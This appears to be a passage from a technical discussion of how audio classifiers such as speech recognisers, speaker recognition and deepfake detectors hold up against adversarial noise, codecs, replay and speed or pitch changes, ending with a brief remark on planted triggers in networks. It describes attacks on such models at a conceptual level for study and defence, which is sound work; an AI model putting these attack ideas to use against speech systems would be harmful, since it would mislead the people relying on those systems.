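Augmentation would expose the network to a limited number of speeds, while this design treats all speeds alike. The guarantee covers only changes that multiply all frequencies by the same factor. Noise or compression can still hide the peaks, and the design cannot help with a generator that leaves no peaks.

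### Input length, preserved content and models of distortion

The argument about random and aligned noise implies a wider gap for longer inputs. For a one-second spoken command with 16,000 samples, random noise would have to be 42 dB louder than an aligned signal to move a linear classifier's score as far. For the 30 seconds of audio that Whisper processes at once, the figure is 57 dB. The formula probably overstates the gap in speech recognition, because each word depends mostly on the sound around it, whereas a speaker's voice or the traces of a synthesiser can be present throughout a recording.

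Longer recordings also give a speech recogniser more chances to fail. If an attack has a 1% chance of causing an error in each word, and the errors are independent, a 20-word sentence has an 18% chance of containing at least one. This helps an attacker who will accept any error. Producing a particular sentence is harder because the attacker has to control every word, although the attacks of Pizzi and colleagues usually succeeded.

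How much a defence can alter a recording depends on what information the classifier uses. A neural codec can discard most of the fine detail and still leave the words clear enough for a speech recogniser to produce a usable transcript, but it can also erase the traces that a deepfake detector relies on. Speaker recognition lies in between, since the defence can blur the words but has to preserve the voice.

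Listeners' expectations limit the attacker in a similar way. Many people will accept a song played slightly faster because it is still the same song, but a large pitch shift in a fraudulent phone call may make the voice sound like someone else's.

Developers can protect classifiers most effectively against distortions that follow a simple rule, such as a change of volume or speed. Replay follows such a rule only approximately. A codec has no simple rule, but developers can run it on their training data. An optimised perturbation depends on the network itself, so developers have to search for it, and with a planted trigger they don't know what to search for.
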